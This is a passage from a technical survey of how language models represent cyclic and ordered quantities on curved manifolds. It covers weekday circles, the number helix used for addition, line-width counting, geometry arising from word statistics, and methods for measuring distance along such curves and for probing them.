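In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from the other prompt, and usually more than replacing all five components. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer's score was on average 2.58 higher than the old one's, which corresponds to a probability about 13 times as high. With the plane that the sparse autoencoder found, the difference was 2.01. That plane also carried over better to other layers. When both layer-8 probes were used in layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a difference of 2.32, while the fitted probe had no useful effect.

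When Engels and colleagues also placed activations in layer 5 of Mistral 7B at points across the plane, inside and outside the circle, the model's answer depended on the angle. Real activations can fall between the days too. In layer 30, the activations for "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday, and those for "very late on Monday" shifted towards Tuesday.

These interventions are good evidence that the plane carries the information about the day, but weaker evidence that the model adds days by adding angles, as the small networks do. Feucht and colleagues (2026) have since argued that Llama answers such questions with base-10 addition.

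### Numbers on a helix

Numbers combine a repeating pattern with steady growth: the last digit starts again after every ten, while the number itself keeps rising. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, add two numbers between 0 and 99. In GPT-J, the activations for different numbers had strong components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 steps, along with a direction that grew roughly in proportion to the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10, and fitted

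$$h_a = C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\big]^\top.$$

Linear regression fits the matrix $C$, which maps the nine functions into activation space. The resulting curve is like an ordinary helix, a circle stretched along a line, except that it has four periods instead of one and so turns at four rates at once.

This shape affects ordinary distance measures. In GPT-J, both the Euclidean distance and the cosine similarity between the activations for two numbers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers with the same last digit have more similar activations than their sizes would suggest.

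Kantamneni and Tegmark measured how much of the behaviour the fit recovers. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with one for the right number, and recorded how much the right answer's score rose. The table gives the rise at the best layer for each kind of replacement.

| Task | Real activation | Helix (9 functions) | 9 principal components | Polynomial |
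|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

For addition, the helix recovers about 86% of the effect of the real activation. The first nine principal components recover 73%, even though they capture as much of the variance as any nine dimensions can. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in random order, it had no such effect, so the result does not come from a formula flexible enough to fit anything. But principal components do better than the helix for multiplication and division, which suggests that the activations contain more structure than the helix captures.

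The proposed method of addition is again the Clock. In 37 + 45, the two numbers sit at 252 and 180 degrees on the circle with period 10. The angles add up to 432 degrees, or 72 degrees after a full turn, which is the position of 2. The other circles and the linear part narrow down which number ending in 2 is right. In GPT-J, attention heads mainly in layers 9–14 copy the two helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14–18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19–27 turn it into scores for possible answers.

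The evidence for these steps comes from replacing the outputs of individual parts of GPT-J. Twenty of the 448 attention heads account for 84% of the heads' combined effect, and 11 of the 28 MLPs account for 95% of theirs. About 1% of the MLPs' neurons (their individual units) were enough for GPT-J to complete 80% of the sums when the rest were held at their averages. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves of the same four periods kept roughly 75% of the performance. GPT-J's mistakes are also consistent with these steps. Its wrong numbers were exactly 10 too low in 46% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 28%.

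Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence for the shape of the inputs is stronger than their evidence for the Clock. They suspect that the MLPs perform its central step using the identity for the cosine of a sum, but they could not isolate that calculation. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B, which probably uses other methods as well.

They also tested whether a straight line would be enough for addition. A line fitted to GPT-J's number activations had an $R^2$ of 0.997, but adding positions along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. A small error along the line is enough to confuse 57 with 58, whereas circles with short periods keep neighbouring numbers well apart.

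### Counting characters to the end of a line

When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continues text with a fixed line width, it must track how many characters are already on the line and decide whether the next word fits. To do this, it has to separate neighbouring numbers over a longer range. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced this calculation in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, using prose they wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

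Gurnee and colleagues found that the average layer 2 activations for the 150 possible character counts formed a twisting curve. It took six dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in these averages, even though a linear probe after layer 1 predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which would normally suggest a single direction for the count. They had started with one-dimensional probes and made little progress. They found the curve through ten features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, each active over one range of counts.

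Deleting the six-dimensional subspace made Claude's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In a sentence where the line had reached 42 characters, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for that count with the averages for other counts, editing only these six dimensions. The replacement changed whether the model broke the line.

The curve fits 150 counts into a few dimensions while giving nearby counts similar activations and distant counts clearly different ones. A line would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between counts, and the model's normalisation steps remove differences in length anyway. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate the counts but use 150 dimensions.

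The compromise also makes the curve ripple. Ideally, the similarity between two counts would fall from 1 to 0 as they move apart and then stay there. A similarity pattern with such a sharp peak needs many frequencies, and a few dimensions have room only for the lowest. For instance, points on a loop in five dimensions, with a constant and two equally strong frequencies, have a cosine similarity of

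$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\Delta + 2\cos 2\Delta}{5}$$

when they are an angle $\Delta$ apart on the loop. This is 1 at 0 degrees and 0 at 72 degrees, falls to −0.25 near 104 degrees, and then climbs back to 0.2 on the opposite side. Gurnee and colleagues found similar bands in the cosines between Claude's count vectors. Modell and colleagues (2025) had reported curves of the same kind for colours, dates and years.

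Claude also has to compare the current count with the width of earlier lines, which it represents on a second curve. Some attention heads do this by rotating one curve against the other. Keeping only one frequency $\omega$, a count $i$ is the point $(\cos\omega i, \sin\omega i)$ and a width $w$ is $(\cos\omega w, \sin\omega w)$. If the head's weights rotate the first point by $\omega\delta$ before taking the dot product, the result is

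$$q^\top k = \cos(\omega(w - i - \delta)),$$

which is highest when exactly $\delta$ characters remain, whatever the width. Two positions on a straight line cannot do this, because their product simply grows with both numbers and has no peak where they match.

One such head cannot distinguish every value, and the first that Gurnee and colleagues describe gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the relevant values. The representation used in the last step is much less curved. Late in the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits on the line from cases where it does not. On real text, that boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

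Understanding the mechanism also let Gurnee and colleagues predict what would cause errors. In records of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" mark a place where counting might need to restart. When they inserted these characters into ordinary text, the counting heads attended partly to them, which disrupted the prediction of the line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

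Counting curves of this kind appear for only some ordered quantities. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) examined bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. One-dimensional curves appeared where the model could compute the quantity from the tokens themselves. The activations had more dimensions or no coherent shape where the model had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning.

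### Circles from word statistics

GPT-2's activations for the days of the week form a circle, but the model cannot do weekday arithmetic, so the need to calculate cannot be the only cause of such shapes. Another possible cause is how often words appear near each other in text. For example, January appears near February and December more often than near August. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) showed that this pattern alone can produce a circle.

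Their proof concerns word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words appear together. With enough dimensions, the dot product of two vectors approximately reproduces a measure of how much more often the two words occur together than chance would predict. Suppose that for months this measure depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Each row of the table of dot products is then the previous row shifted by one place, and for any table of this kind the principal components are sines and cosines. If the measure also falls off exponentially with distance, a month at angle $\theta$ gets the vector

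$$\big[\,a_1\cos\theta,\ a_1\sin\theta,\ a_2\cos 2\theta,\ a_2\sin 2\theta,\ \dots\big], \qquad a_n \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi^2\sigma^2 n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the distance over which co-occurrence fades, in half-years. For $\sigma = 1$, the second pair of coordinates is about half as large as the first and the third about a third as large. The first pair draws the circle, and the smaller ones add ripples.

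Sequences that do not repeat, such as historical years, form an open curve with ripples. The theory also explains why a linear probe can read a year off such a curve. A weighted sum of sines and cosines can approximate a straight line, and each extra component improves the approximation. Karkada and colleagues found that the predicted shapes closely matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and activations in large language models.

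In their most surprising experiment, Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics. The months still formed a circle in the right order in the embeddings (they left out "May", which has other meanings). Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and how often each month co-occurs with them still indicates its place in the year. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

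Language models do more than reproduce pair statistics. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the representations of the months formed a more circular pattern from layer to layer, which a theory with one fixed vector per word cannot explain. The theory also explains little about how Claude represents character counts, since a count is not a word that appears next to other words. The argument from limited dimensions explains those representations better.

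In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about months with a different kind of model. They trained an autoencoder to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage, using only 1,000 dimensions. The words' vectors therefore overlap, and this overlap, which researchers have usually treated as noise, helps the model reconstruct the words. "December" overlaps with "Christmas", so the presence of one supports the reconstruction of the other. If a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancel. As a result, the months form a circle.

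The circle depends on having few dimensions relative to the number of features. In a test with 12 artificial features in a repeating pattern of correlations, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. Weight decay encourages the arrangements in which features share dimensions. Karkada and colleagues found month circles even in embeddings with as many dimensions as words, but those models learn to reproduce word co-occurrence, while the autoencoder has to reproduce the words themselves.

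Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of circle. Some arise because a network records whether correlated things are present, and others because it stores a value, such as the cosine of an angle, that it needs for a calculation. The circles for modular addition are of the second kind, because every sum appeared only once in their data and so there were no correlations to learn. The two kinds can look identical in a plot. GPT-2's weekday circle could well be of the first kind, while the interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggest that a model can also use a circle that came from correlations in its data.

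Other patterns in text should produce other shapes. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the argument from repeating sequences to a much wider class of symmetries. Its theory reproduces the circle of months and accounts for a sphere that researchers had found in language models' representations of stars and other celestial objects.

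### Shapes that the prompt imposes

The geometry can still change after training. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, gave models a scrambled order of the weekdays and told them that the normal order no longer applied. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and averaged them for each day over many questions.

In Gemma-31B, the distances between days had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the normal one, where 1 is a perfect match. At the day's own token, the activations still followed the normal order. This fits the account from word statistics, since the inherited circle is there at first and the instructions replace it by the end of the prompt.

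Stating in the prompt that the sequence wraps around also made the shape more circular. David and Fomin compared four versions of the prompt. They divided the distance between the last and first items by the typical distance between neighbours, so a closed ring scores about 1 and an open chain scores more.

| What the prompt contains | Gemma-31B | Qwen-27B |
|---|---|---|
| The list only | 2.09 | 1.96 |
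| The list, with the last and first items named together | 2.19 | 1.84 |
| The wrap-around, stated through position numbers | 1.47 | 1.85 |
| The wrap-around, stated with the two items named together | 1.09 | 1.36 |

In Gemma-31B, naming the two items together without stating their relation had no effect, so stating the relation, rather than repeating the words, closed the ring. The result for Qwen-27B is less clear, as only the last version made much difference. These figures come from only three scrambled orders. However, the score in Gemma-31B also fell, from 2.7 to 1.06, when the weekdays were replaced with unrelated nouns, which have no circular order of their own.

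David and Fomin replaced the activation for one day with the activation for another, and in every case they tested, Gemma-31B named the day that followed the second one in the new order. Because they replaced the entire activation, this shows that the model used the day's identity and the stated order, but it doesn't show whether the model used the ring. The effect also depends on the model, since in Qwen-9B the normal weekday order remained stronger than the new one.

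### What remains of the linear representation hypothesis

All this contradicts the claim that every feature is a single direction with a strength. No weighted version of one fixed vector can represent seven days that are all equally "present" and follow each other in a loop. It does not contradict the idea that an activation is a sum of separate contributions, and Engels and colleagues propose to keep that part. In their multidimensional version of the linear representation hypothesis,

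$$h \approx \sum_i V_i\, \mathbf{f}_i,$$

where each $\mathbf{f}_i$ is an irreducible feature with a few coordinates, and the matrix $V_i$ places it in its own small subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. An ordinary one-dimensional feature is the case in which $V_i$ has a single column.

The known curves need few dimensions, although the activations have thousands. The weekday circle needs two, the character count about six and the number helix at most nine. Engels and colleagues call such features linear in the sense that each stays within a small linear subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. Linear tools can therefore still find the subspace, read the sine and cosine of an angle from it, or delete it.

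Defenders of single directions can reasonably reply that a curve can always be split into many such directions. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the character-count curve from ten features with little error, and they regard the two descriptions as views of the same object. They argue that the curve is the simpler description, because the rotation that compares counts with line widths is one operation on a curve but a long list of interactions between separate features. On this view, the choice depends partly on which description makes the calculation easier to understand, and experiments on the shape alone will not settle it.

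The definition of irreducibility does not settle it either, because it concerns how the data are distributed, not what the model does with them, and it permits only rotations and shifts. If two independent coordinates fill a square, a shear turns the square into a parallelogram, and no rotation makes the coordinates independent again. A shear can therefore make a reducible feature irreducible without changing the number of dimensions it spans.

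## Distance along a curve and what cosine similarity reports

When the activations for a feature lie on a curve, a researcher can measure the distance between two of them along the chord, which is the straight line joining them, or along the arc, which is the stretch of curve between them. Cosine similarity tracks the chord's length, so on some curves two points can have high cosine similarity even though they are far apart along the arc.

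### Seven days on a circle

If the days of the week lie at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, days that are $k$ apart are $2\pi k/7$ apart along the arc and $2\sin(\pi k/7)$ apart along the chord.

| Days apart | Chord | Arc | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.80 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 2.69 | −0.90 |

All three measures rank the days in the same order, so any of them works for finding the days nearest to Monday. Only arc length is proportional to the number of days separating two points. The arc for three days is three times as long as the arc for one, but the chord is only 2.25 times as long, and the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) is about five times as large.

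*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* shows that the agreement about order holds for vectors of length 1 in any number of dimensions, provided that "arc" means the shortest path over the surface of the sphere. For an angle $\theta$ between two vectors,

$$1 - \cos\theta = \frac{\theta^2}{2} - \frac{\theta^4}{24} + \dots,$$

so for small angles the cosine distance is about half the squared arc. For neighbouring days this approximation gives 0.40, close to the true value of 0.38. For days three apart it gives 3.63, while the true value is 1.90.

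The weekday circle is a convenient case because the shortest path over the sphere runs along the circle itself. If a curve winds around on the sphere, the shortest path between two of its points leaves the curve, as the chord does. Cosine similarity and distance along the curve can then differ even on which of two points is closer to a third.

### Numbers on a helix

A simplified version of the number helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to real models shows how badly the two can disagree. Keep its four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, make them equally large and drop the linear term. The cosine between the vectors for two numbers $a$ and $b$ is then the average

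$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{T\in\{2,5,10,100\}} \cos\frac{2\pi(a-b)}{T}.$$

The cosine similarity between 0 and 1 is (−1 + 0.31 + 0.81 + 1.00)/4, or about 0.28. The numbers 0 and 10 have the same positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so their cosine similarity is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.81)/4, or about 0.95. Even 0 and 50 have a cosine similarity of 0.50.

This cosine puts numbers in the wrong order by size, but it is an excellent measure of whether two numbers share a last digit. Among the numbers up to 99, the nine others that end in 0 all have a cosine of at least 0.50 with 0, and no other number has a cosine above 0.38 with it. Distance along the helix is right for size, since it is ten times as long from 0 to 10 as from 0 to 1, but it doesn't reflect the last digit that 0 and 10 share.

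Each of these distances between 0 and 10 is useful for a different purpose, so no single one is the real distance. A model that adds numbers needs several, because it has to get both the last digit and the rough size right.

The relevant distance can also change with the prompt. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) tested several candidate distances between labels on the same activations. For each candidate, they searched for a linear projection to three dimensions in which the straight-line distances between activations matched the candidate distances as closely as possible. They then measured the remaining mismatch, called stress, on held-out examples. The candidates included the difference between two labels, the difference between their logarithms, the chord between labels placed on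 a circle, and a "cluster" distance that is 0 for equal labels and 1 for all others.

Tiblias and colleagues used prompts describing three people who each did something on a different date. When a prompt ended by asking who did it first, a circle best fitted the activations at the last token in nearly every model. When the same kind of sentence about dates was followed by a question about who was born in spring, clusters fitted best in every model. For lengths of time, such as a day or four years, the logarithmic distance usually fitted best, although they warn that their labels were also spaced logarithmically.

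Tiblias and colleagues repeated the search with random labels, because a search over projections could in principle find a shape in anything. For a candidate that combined an event's duration with its starting date, stress in Llama 3.2 3B was 0.11 with the true labels and 0.63 with random ones, so the shapes are not artefacts of the search. Choosing between shapes is harder because their stress can be similar. On prompts about cities around the world, it was 0.10 for a sphere and 0.12 for a candidate based on geodesics. For the time prompts, they needed repeated cross-validation and 500 resamplings to pick the best candidate for each task. They suggest that a model may hold several valid geometries at once. The toy helix shows how that could work, since projections onto the circles with periods 10 and 100 give different distances between the same numbers.

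### When path length matches the feature

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, worked out conditions under which length along a curve of activations equals distance in the feature, up to a choice of unit. They define a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between every two of them, which is more general than a metric given by a matrix at each point. A feature that is either present or absent has one value. Years form an interval, with the number of years between two dates as the distance. Hues form a circle, with distance measured around the colour wheel, and nested categories can have distances along a tree.

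The theory concerns the direction of a feature's contribution to an activation, so every vector in it has length 1. One of its two hypotheses, "continuous correspondence", is that a continuous map $\phi$ takes each value $z$ of the feature to its own vector $\phi(z)$. An interval of values then gives an unbroken curve that never crosses itself, and a circle of values gives a closed loop. The map may stretch some parts of the curve and squeeze others.

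The other hypothesis links cosine similarity to distance. For any two values closer than some small limit,

$$\cos(\phi(z),\phi(z')) = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance in the feature and $g$ is a smooth function that decreases at zero. Nearby values must therefore have a cosine that depends only on how far apart they are, and not on where they are. For values further apart, the cosine can do anything.

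These assumptions are enough to determine lengths. For vectors of length 1, the squared chord is $2 - 2\cos(u,v)$. Since $g(0) = 1$, expanding $g$ near zero gives

$$\|\phi(z)-\phi(z')\|^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) = -2g'(0)\,d^2 + \text{terms in } d^4,$$

so a short step of size $d$ in the feature becomes a chord of length about $c\,d$, with $c = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}$. Now cut a path of length $L$ into $n$ equal steps. The error in each step is at most a constant times $(L/n)^2$, so the total error is at most a constant times $L^2/n$, which disappears as the steps get shorter. The chords add up to the length of the curve, and therefore

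$$L_{\text{activations}} = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; L_{\text{feature}}.$$

Shortest paths in the feature become shortest paths on the manifold, and a researcher can use this without knowing $g$. For the weekday circle, with $d$ in days, the cosine is $\cos(2\pi d/7)$, so $c = 2\pi/7$, or 0.90 per day, which is the arc in the table above.

The result is more useful for curves with ripples. In the five-dimensional loop discussed earlier, the cosine rises again beyond 104 degrees, so the opposite side of the loop looks nearer than a point 104 degrees away. For a small angle $\Delta$ between two points, the cosine is about $1 - \Delta^2$, so $c = \sqrt{2}$. The lengths along the loop are then 2.57 for 104 degrees and 4.44 for 180 degrees, in the same order and proportion as the angles.

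The hardest assumption to satisfy is that $g$ is the same everywhere on the curve. It might hold at least roughly for the months of the year, because in the theory of Karkada and colleagues the dot product between two months' vectors depends only on the interval between the months.

The theorem also requires the feature to have intermediate values. If a feature has only seven values, there is no continuous path from Monday to Tuesday, and any length depends on points that a researcher has added. The choice of points hardly matters on the weekday circle, where the straight line between neighbouring days has length 0.87 and the arc has length 0.90. It matters more on the toy helix, where the chord from 0 to 1 has length 1.20 and the curve between them has length 1.72, with all vectors rescaled to length 1. However, nobody has checked whether the model uses the number 0.5 at that place.

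### Colours, years and dates

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on three features: colours, dates and years. For colours and dates, they used an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector with 3,072 coordinates. For the years of the twentieth century, they used the layer 7 activations of GPT-2 from which Engels and colleagues had extracted a representation of those years. They estimated lengths along each curve by linking every point to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the links.

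The years came out in nearly perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between the year and its position along the curve. But the lengths did not match the number of years between two points, because recent years lay further apart. Modell and colleagues then tried another distance,

$$d(y,y') = \big|\log(2019-y) - \log(2019-y')\big|,$$

where 2019 is the year OpenAI released GPT-2. With this distance the correlation with length along the curve was 0.99. Under this formula, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. A separate statistic, which equals 1 if distance completely determines the cosine, was 0.84.

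The number of days between dates around the yearly cycle had a correlation of 0.97 with length along the curve. Cosine similarity did not follow that distance for dates far apart, which the theory allows. For colours, Modell and colleagues call the match with distance around the colour wheel only weakly plausible.

The result for dates is probably the most convincing, because the distance that worked was the first one the researchers tried. Points in order along a curve always perfectly fit a distance defined by their own positions along it, so a good fit is only informative if the formula is simple or fixed in advance. The formula for years is simple, but the researchers tried it only after the obvious one had failed.

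The matches for colours and dates also appeared only after Modell and colleagues had reduced the embeddings to their first few principal components. The components they discarded often had clear structure too. Their best explanation is that similarity of meaning involves much more than position in the year. If so, the cosine between the full embeddings of two dates would also depend on whatever else the model associates with them.

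### Why a curve would bend

Models use more than two dimensions to represent an interval of values, even though the values could lie along a gentle arc in two. Modell and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions make more functions of the value available to the next layer. A layer processes an activation largely by taking weighted sums of its coordinates. If a model stores a value $z$ between 0 and 1 on a straight line, every weighted sum rises steadily with $z$, falls steadily or stays constant, so none can pick out values near the middle.

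If the model also stores $z^2$, the points $(z, z^2)$ form a curve, and the weighted sum $4z - 4z^2$ is 0 at both ends and 1 at $z = 0.5$. Storing the powers of $z$ up to $z^p$ makes every polynomial up to degree $p$ available. If all vectors must also have length 1, the curve winds through $p + 2$ dimensions.

This argument is about why curves would be useful, and it isn't evidence that training produces them for this reason. It does predict that two-dimensional plots will miss part of a curve's shape. Engels and colleagues had plotted Mistral 7B's representations of weekdays and months in two dimensions, where they look like circles. Modell and colleagues added a third principal component and found that both loops also weave up and down.

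Extra dimensions are useful, but they also make chords harder to interpret. Each additional function of $z$ adds its own differences to the Euclidean distance, so the chord between two values combines their differences across all the functions the model represents, weighted by each function's scale in activation space.

### Shortest routes through a graph

Researchers rarely know the curve, so they must estimate its length from scattered points. The classic method is Isomap, introduced in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, 2000). It links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours, gives each link its Euclidean length, and takes the length of the shortest route through the links as the distance between two points. It assumes that short chords stay close to the manifold even if long ones do not. *Efficient Representations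 of Signals in Nonlinear Signal Processing* (2021) notes that without noise the estimate converges to the true distance as the number of points grows and the neighbourhoods shrink.

With few points, the estimated distance depends heavily on $k$. On the weekday circle, the true distance between days three apart is 2.69. If each day is linked to its two nearest neighbours ($k = 2$), the shortest route takes three steps and has length 2.60. With four neighbours, a route can skip a day, and the length falls to 2.43. With six, every day is linked to every other, and the shortest route is the chord, with length 1.95.

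Some researchers divide graph distance by Euclidean distance to show that a manifold is curved. In *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations* (2026), this ratio averaged 2.36 for one text-embedding model when each point was linked to its 10 nearest neighbours, and 1.82 with 30. Three other models gave almost the same numbers. But the ratio can exceed 1 on a flat surface. On a flat square grid where each point is linked to its four nearest points, the shortest route between opposite corners of a unit square has length 2 and the diagonal has length 1.41, so the ratio is also 1.41. Adding diagonal links lowers it to 1.

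Too many neighbours also create shortcuts, which are links between parts of the manifold that are far apart along it. For example, the ends of a horseshoe that covers 350 degrees of a circle of radius 1 are 6.11 apart along the curve but 0.17 apart across the gap. A single link across the gap reduces the measured distance between the ends from 6.11 to 0.17, and it also shortens the route between most pairs of points on opposite arms. Such a link is correct if the feature is the day of the year, because 31 December is next to 1 January, but it is an error if the feature is the years from 1900 to 1999, because the first and last years are far apart.

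Linking each point to too few neighbours can disconnect the graph. In the toy helix, the nine nearest neighbours of each number up to 99 are the other numbers with the same last digit. A graph with nine or fewer neighbours per point therefore splits into ten pieces, with no path from 57 to 58. Modell and colleagues chose the smallest $k$ that kept their graphs connected. They report that shortcuts can still cause "enormous errors" and that researchers often have to remove bad links by hand.

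Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg (2024), in *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature*, developed a way to automate this. Removing the longest links is not enough, because shortcuts are not always longer than good links. Saidi and colleagues instead look at the neighbours of the two points that a link connects. If the link has a curvature of

$$\kappa = 1 - W,$$

then $W$ is the average number of links it takes to get from the neighbours of one point to those of the other, when each neighbour has the best available partner. In a well-connected region many neighbours coincide, and $\kappa$ is close to 1. If the link is the only bridge between two regions, every route from one set of neighbours to the other has to go to the bridge, over it and on, so $W = 3$ and $\kappa = -2$.

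Some good links also have very negative curvature, so the algorithm runs a second check. It temporarily removes all suspicious links and measures the remaining route between the endpoints of each. It restores a link if that route is short and leaves it out if the route is long, since the link was then probably a shortcut. *Sobolev–Ricci Curvature* (2026) confirms that distances alone do not reliably separate shortcuts from good links, but also finds that Ollivier–Ricci curvature alone often misclassifies links, and proposes a different curvature. Saidi and colleagues tested their algorithm on synthetic shapes and on RNA measurements from single cells, whose noise may be quite unlike the variation in a language model's activations.

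Even an imperfect graph can improve on straight lines. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, had three language models play about 2,000 characters, or personas, and computed one average activation for each. They then checked whether distances between these averages predicted similarity of behaviour. Each test case consisted of a persona, another that answered questions similarly, and a third that answered them very differently. A distance passes if it puts the similar persona nearer, so guessing gives 50%. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

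| Distance | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| Cosine | 61.5% |
| Euclidean | 62.1% |
| Euclidean, rescaled by the overall covariance | 64.3% |
| Isomap | 65.8% |
| Graph with locally rescaled steps | 68.2% |

The last method counts a step as longer if personas in that region rarely vary in the step's direction. It beat Euclidean distance by 5 to 6 percentage points in all three models, and changing the number of neighbours by a factor of two shifted Llama's result by little more than one point. However, the cases were meant to be easy, since the dissimilar persona had to be at least three times as far away in behaviour as the similar one. The best distance still failed nearly a third of the time, so distance along the manifold is not a good guide to behaviour.

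### Averages, noise and other features

A researcher who knows the values of a feature doesn't need the graph. Wurgaft and colleagues reduced Llama's activations to 64 principal components and averaged them over all prompts with the same correct answer. They drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, through these averages and closed it into a loop for weekdays and months. To get the distance between two values, they divided the curve between them into 150 steps and added up the steps' Euclidean lengths. These distances had a correlation of 0.89 or above with distances between the model's outputs.

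A spline passes through the averages in a fixed order, so it cannot skip any of them. For letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues supplied that order, so distance along the curve necessarily grows from A to Z, and the data determine only the spacing. For weekdays and months, the order came from the angle of each average in the first two principal components.

Averaging also reduces noise, which distorts distances badly in high dimensions. Suppose activations lie on the weekday circle, but each of their 4,096 coordinates has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The noise adds about $2 \times 4096 \times 0.02^2$, or 3.28, to the squared distance between any two activations. Days three apart are then only 1.33 times as far apart as neighbouring days, instead of 2.25 times. Averaging 100 prompts for each day divides the added amount by 100 and brings the ratio back to 2.21.

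Wurgaft and colleagues averaged activations over just seven prompts for each weekday and about ten for each age. Their spline passes exactly through every average, so any remaining noise adds wiggles that lengthen the curve. Averages also hide how much an activation varies from one context to the next, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge for their personas. If that variation is large, a path between two averages may be far from the activations the model produces on any single prompt.

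The variation is often not noise at all but other features. An activation for a song title may contain its release year, its genre and the language of its lyrics. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes such an activation as

$$x = \phi(z) + \eta(\xi),$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the curve for the feature of interest and $\eta(\xi)$ is everything else. The average over all prompts with the same $z$ is $\phi(z)$ plus the average of $\eta(\xi)$ for that $z$. If the other features are independent of $z$, their average is a constant, which shifts the curve without changing its shape. If they are not, they bend it. Were older songs in a dataset mostly jazz and newer ones mostly hip-hop, the curve for release year would contain a step from jazz to hip-hop, and distance along it would partly measure genre.

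Modell's Manifold Probe estimates the part of the activation that varies with the feature. It searches for smooth functions $f(z)$ that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates can predict well, each uncorrelated with those already found. A second regression then finds a direction in activation space for each function, and the functions and directions together trace out the curve. The method penalises sharp bends and uses the data to set the strength of the penalty, so its curve, unlike the spline of Wurgaft and colleagues, does not have to pass through every average.

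The Manifold Probe still assumes that the other features are independent of $z$, so it would not remove the influence of genre in the example. It also needs a lot of data. For release years in Llama 2 7B, Modell used 29,503 songs, films and books, half of them for testing. Modell estimates that the largest current models might require tens of thousands of examples. When fewer are available, Modell recommends first reducing the activations to their principal components. This helps if the curve lies in the directions of greatest variance, but it could remove a feature that accounts for little of the variance.

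## What linear probes read from a curved feature

Linear probes have a better record than cosine similarity or steering vectors, and they often work on curved features too. High accuracy shows that a probe can decode a feature from the activations, but the feature may not lie along one direction. The simplest example is a feature whose values lie on a circle.

### One probe on a circle

Take the weekday circle of radius 1 again, in a plane spanned by two perpendicular unit vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$. Day $k$ sits at the angle $\theta = 2\pi k/7$, so its activation is

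$$h = c + \cos\theta\, u_1 + \sin\theta\, u_2,$$

where $c$ does not depend on the day. For any weights $w$ and offset $b$, the output of a linear probe is then

$$w^\top h + b = A\cos(\theta - \varphi) + B.$$

The weights set the height $A$ and position $\varphi$ of this wave but cannot change its shape. With $w = u_1$ the probe reads the cosine of the angle, up to a constant, and with $w = u_2$ it reads the sine. No single probe reads the angle itself, because the wave rises over half of the circle and falls over the other half, so almost every output corresponds to two angles. The cosine and sine together determine the angle, but computing it from them takes a nonlinear step.

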